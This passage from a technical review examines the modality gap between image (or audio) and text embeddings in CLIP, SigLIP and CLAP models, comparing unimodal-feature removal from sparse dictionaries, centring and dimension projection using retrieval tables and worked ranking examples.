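| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.882 | 0.760 | 0.898 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.707 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.909 | 0.891 | 0.917 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.520 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.951 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.633 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.966 |
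| SigLIP | 0.969 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.079 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.330 |

The full reconstructions have almost the same difference between image and text means as CLIP's own embeddings, so the dictionaries capture the gap. Removing unimodal features reduces the gap by 88 to 97 per cent, depending on the model.

This result follows partly from the method, because the difference in means is a sum over features that fire unequally, and the test deletes the features that fire most unequally. But if many features with scores of 0.2 or 0.8 had together carried the offset, the test would have kept them all and the gap would have remained. The gap mostly disappeared, so in these dictionaries the offset is concentrated in features that are close to purely unimodal.

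On LAION, where the team trained the dictionaries, removing the unimodal features lowers the smaller CLIP model's recall by 0.122 (0.125 in the team's separate calculation) and leaves the larger OpenCLIP model's recall unchanged. The other models' recall changes by less than 0.02 in either direction. On COCO, every model loses recall, from 0.030 for the larger CLIP model to 0.104 for the smaller one, and the larger OpenCLIP model loses 0.045. On ImageNet, removal barely changes accuracy and sometimes raises it. The abstract's statement that removal collapses the gap "without harming performance" is therefore fair for ImageNet, roughly fair for five models on LAION, and wrong for COCO.

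Every comparison also starts from reconstructions, which retrieve less well than the original embeddings. For the smaller CLIP model, recall@1 on LAION is 0.97 with the original embeddings and 0.882 with the full reconstructions. Removing features might look more or less harmful if the dictionaries had kept everything in the embeddings.

Centring does better on both measures, bringing the difference in means close to zero and slightly raising recall for five of the six models. If the gap were only a difference in means, removing it would not require a dictionary. The case for removing features therefore depends on the rest of the distribution, which Dhimoïla and colleagues compared on CLIP using several methods. In the next table, both classifiers are used to tell images from texts, and a score of 0.50 is chance.

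| Method | Difference in means | Linear classifier | Nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centring each modality | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Projecting out the difference in means | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Projecting out a few embedding dimensions | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Removing unimodal features | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Centring hardly affects the nearest-neighbour test. Projecting out the difference in means, which deletes all variation along that direction, has a slightly larger effect. Only removing the unimodal features brings the test near chance. This is the best evidence that weaker unimodal features contribute to the separation, because centring would remove markers that were exactly constant. The test is still right 63 per cent of the time after removal, so the distributions don't merge completely. The remaining difference in means is 0.01 in this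 table and 0.04 in the previous one, although both concern CLIP, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The fourth method comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that only a few embedding dimensions differ much on average between images and texts, and that two of them are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. When they set the dimensions with the largest differences to zero one after another, the gap gradually closed, but retrieval dropped sharply and recovered only partly. Each dimension mixes many features, so deleting it also deletes content that the model uses for matching. Removing features is more precise, at least in the larger models.

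Schrodi and colleagues have other evidence that the two clouds differ in shape. They averaged the embeddings of each class in three sets of 100 ImageNet classes, separately for images and texts, and ranked each class's neighbours in both modalities. The rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs of neighbours, as unrelated rankings would. Many of these pairs are presumably distant classes whose order means little, so the figure exaggerates the difference between close neighbours. Still, shifting one cloud by a constant vector could not make the rankings agree.

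Removing unimodal features also transfers across datasets better than centring does. When the team centred the other datasets with LAION averages, the gap partly returned. For the smaller CLIP model on COCO, it was 0.354, compared with 0.153 after removal. The average embedding depends on what the dataset shows, so centring has to be redone for each one, though this requires only a sample of the new dataset.

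### When removal changes the ranking

Dhimoïla and colleagues also explain when removing a component that is not constant should preserve the search ranking. They split a query embedding into orthogonal modality and content parts. Removing the modality part flips the order of two candidates only if that part favours one candidate by more than the content part favours the other. So if the modality part's dot products with the candidates differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the order stays the same whenever the content part favours one candidate by more than $\varepsilon$.

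Suppose the content of a photograph adds 0.04 more to the right caption's score than to a wrong one's, but the image marker has a dot product 0.05 higher with the wrong caption. The wrong caption then scores higher, and removing the marker corrects the mistake. If the marker's difference were 0.03, the right caption would score higher with or without it.

The paper concludes that modality information varies enough between candidates that removing it can change rankings dramatically. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that visual and textual information are nearly orthogonal, which should guarantee that rankings stay the same. On LAION, recall barely changes for five of the models, which fits near-orthogonality. The smaller CLIP model loses so much recall that its unimodal features must contain content useful for matching.

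The proof also covers only removing the modality part from the query, whereas the experiment filters both images and captions. Recall is computed on embeddings scaled to length 1, so a caption that loses more of its length to the filter is scaled up more afterward. Suppose caption A has a content part of length 0.6 and a dot product of 0.30 with the photograph's content, while caption B has a content part of length 0.9 and a dot product of 0.33. Caption B ranks first before removal. After removal and rescaling, the values are 0.30/0.6 = 0.50 and 0.33/0.9 = 0.37, so caption A ranks first, even though the modality parts are at right angles to everything else.

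A similar effect probably explains why the correction that Liang and colleagues tried does so badly. It centres each modality and then adds the midpoint of the two averages to every embedding. This lowers recall@1 on LAION by 0.084 on average, whereas centring alone raises it by 0.010. If $a$ and $b$ are a centred image and caption and $r$ is the added vector, their dot product becomes

$$(a+r)\cdot(b+r)=a\cdot b+a\cdot r+b\cdot r+r\cdot r$$

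For a given image, the term $b\cdot r$ still varies from caption to caption but does not depend on the image, so captions that lie in the direction of $r$ have an advantage in every search. Adding a random vector instead lowers recall by 0.062, a little less, perhaps because embeddings vary more along their own averages than along a random direction.

### Mixing a picture with words

In the FashionIQ test, a photograph and a written change together form a search query. Across the six models, the nearest-neighbour classifier of Dhimoïla and colleagues could tell these queries from real image embeddings 86 to 99 per cent of the time when they were formed by ordinary addition, and 61 to 77 per cent of the time when only the words' shared features were added. The 77 per cent is the main text's figure for the smaller CLIP model, for which the appendix gives 63 per cent. The two tables agree on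 the other five models.

The photograph keeps all its features in this test, including the image marker, so deleting the words' text-only features leaves a query with an image marker and some extra content. That query is much more like an image embedding. The result supports the view that unimodal features carry most of what identifies an input's modality.

The evidence that the features are useless for the search is weaker. For the smaller CLIP model, searching with the photograph alone gives a recall of 0.567 and with the words alone 0.499, while using both gives about 0.68 with or without the words' unimodal features. Deleting those features raises recall slightly in all six models, so they do not seem to help. Dhimoïla and colleagues do not compare this deletion with subtracting the average text embedding from the words, which is simpler and would also remove a constant text marker.

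### The gap between sound and text

A similar gap exists in CLAP models, which match sound recordings with captions as CLIP matches images with captions. *COMET* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2026) examined this gap without a sparse dictionary, so it is a useful check on whether the pattern depends on autoencoders.

They first subtract the average audio embedding and the average text embedding. They then find one direction in audio and one in text along which matching embeddings vary together as much as possible. Each later pair of directions must be at right angles to those already chosen. This gives a ranked list of up to 1,024 pairs, one for each dimension of the embeddings. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds them all in under a second.

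Only about the first 100 pairs matter for matching. On test recordings, they contribute 0.1931 of the 0.1937 that all the pairs contribute to the similarity of a recording and its caption. Zhu and colleagues call the other 924 pairs a modality-private tail. It holds roughly 17 per cent of the squared length of the centred text embeddings and 13 per cent of that of the audio embeddings. The tail has little shared variation because the pairs are ranked by it, but how quickly shared variation declines, and how much of the embedding remains after that point, are findings about the model.

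To see how each part affects the gap, they trained a system to write captions from text embeddings alone and then gave it audio embeddings. The more the two kinds of embedding differ, the worse the captions should be. The table gives SPIDEr scores, which measure how well the captions match human-written ones, on two audio datasets.

| Embeddings given to the captioning system | Clotho | AudioCaps |
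|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.6 | 23.3 |
| Audio average replaced with text average | 20.7 | 30.4 |
| Averages and tail removed, separate audio and text directions kept | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| Averages and tail removed, 100 matched coordinates only | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| System trained on audio embeddings instead | 26.8 | 40.3 |

On Clotho, correcting the average recovers 34 per cent of the performance lost relative to a system trained on audio; on AudioCaps, it recovers 42 per cent. Removing the tail helps a little more. The largest improvement on AudioCaps comes from giving the system the 100 coordinates themselves, so the difference between the audio and text directions in a pair no longer matters. With this change, the gap does not measurably reduce performance.

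For CLIP, this supports Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that the offset between the modalities' averages is only part of the gap, and that much modality-specific content can be removed without harming matching. A captioning system that Zhu and colleagues trained and tested on the tails alone scored 6.9 on Clotho, compared with 3.9 for a system with no input.

The last step also points to a difference between modalities that the removal test could not detect. A shared feature in a sparse dictionary has one direction for both modalities, so once the unimodal features are deleted, a concept cannot have one direction in images and another in text. Lee and colleagues argue that CLIP's concepts do differ in this way, and in the audio model such differences account for a substantial part of the gap. But Zhu and colleagues' directions are not single concepts. The strongest responds to traffic together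 with birdsong, so the mismatch may involve mixtures of sounds rather than individual ones.

### Description, influence and cause

The claim that unimodal features account for the gap can mean three different things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In its weakest sense, it means that the features describe the gap. The removal test supports this well for matching-pursuit dictionaries, since the features that fire on one modality contain nearly all of the difference in means and most of what the nearest-neighbour test detects. Because the test removes the markers and the weaker features together, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

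A different claim is that the gap shapes the dictionary. The reconstruction loss rewards an autoencoder for representing the offset, because an average cosine of 0.3 within a modality means that the modality's mean embedding accounts for about 30 per cent of each embedding's squared length. Omitting the offset would increase the loss far more than omitting almost any concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues found spurious unimodal features with artificial data in which every embedding contained a strong modality marker, which fits this claim. But they tried no dataset without markers, so the markers might not have contributed to the spurious features.

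A comparison across their six models supports the same conclusion. The two OpenCLIP models have the smallest differences in means on LAION, 0.51 and 0.63, and the highest values of $\rho$ without the penalty, 4.07 and 8.74, so shared features are involved in most of their image–caption similarity. SigLIP2 has the largest difference in means, 1.08, and a $\rho$ of only 0.71. The smaller CLIP model partly breaks the pattern, with the lowest $\rho$, 0.33, but a middling difference of 0.72. This is only weak evidence, because there are just six models and markers can lower $\rho$ directly.

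The strongest claim is that unimodal features cause the gap. Researchers train the autoencoder after CLIP is finished, so the autoencoder cannot have caused the gap, but whatever in CLIP's training produced the directions it later finds could have. Deleting features from finished embeddings does not test this. The experiments that change the gap by changing the training, such as swapping images and captions, do not use dictionaries.

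However, the accounts of the gap's origin suggest different features. A constant component that shrinks the differences between cosines at low temperature would appear in a dictionary as a marker that fires on every input of one modality. Details that captions leave out would appear as rarer image-only features, such as the one for bad cropping. Rare features hardly change the averages, but they could keep images and texts distinguishable after centring, which is roughly what Dhimoïla and colleagues observe.
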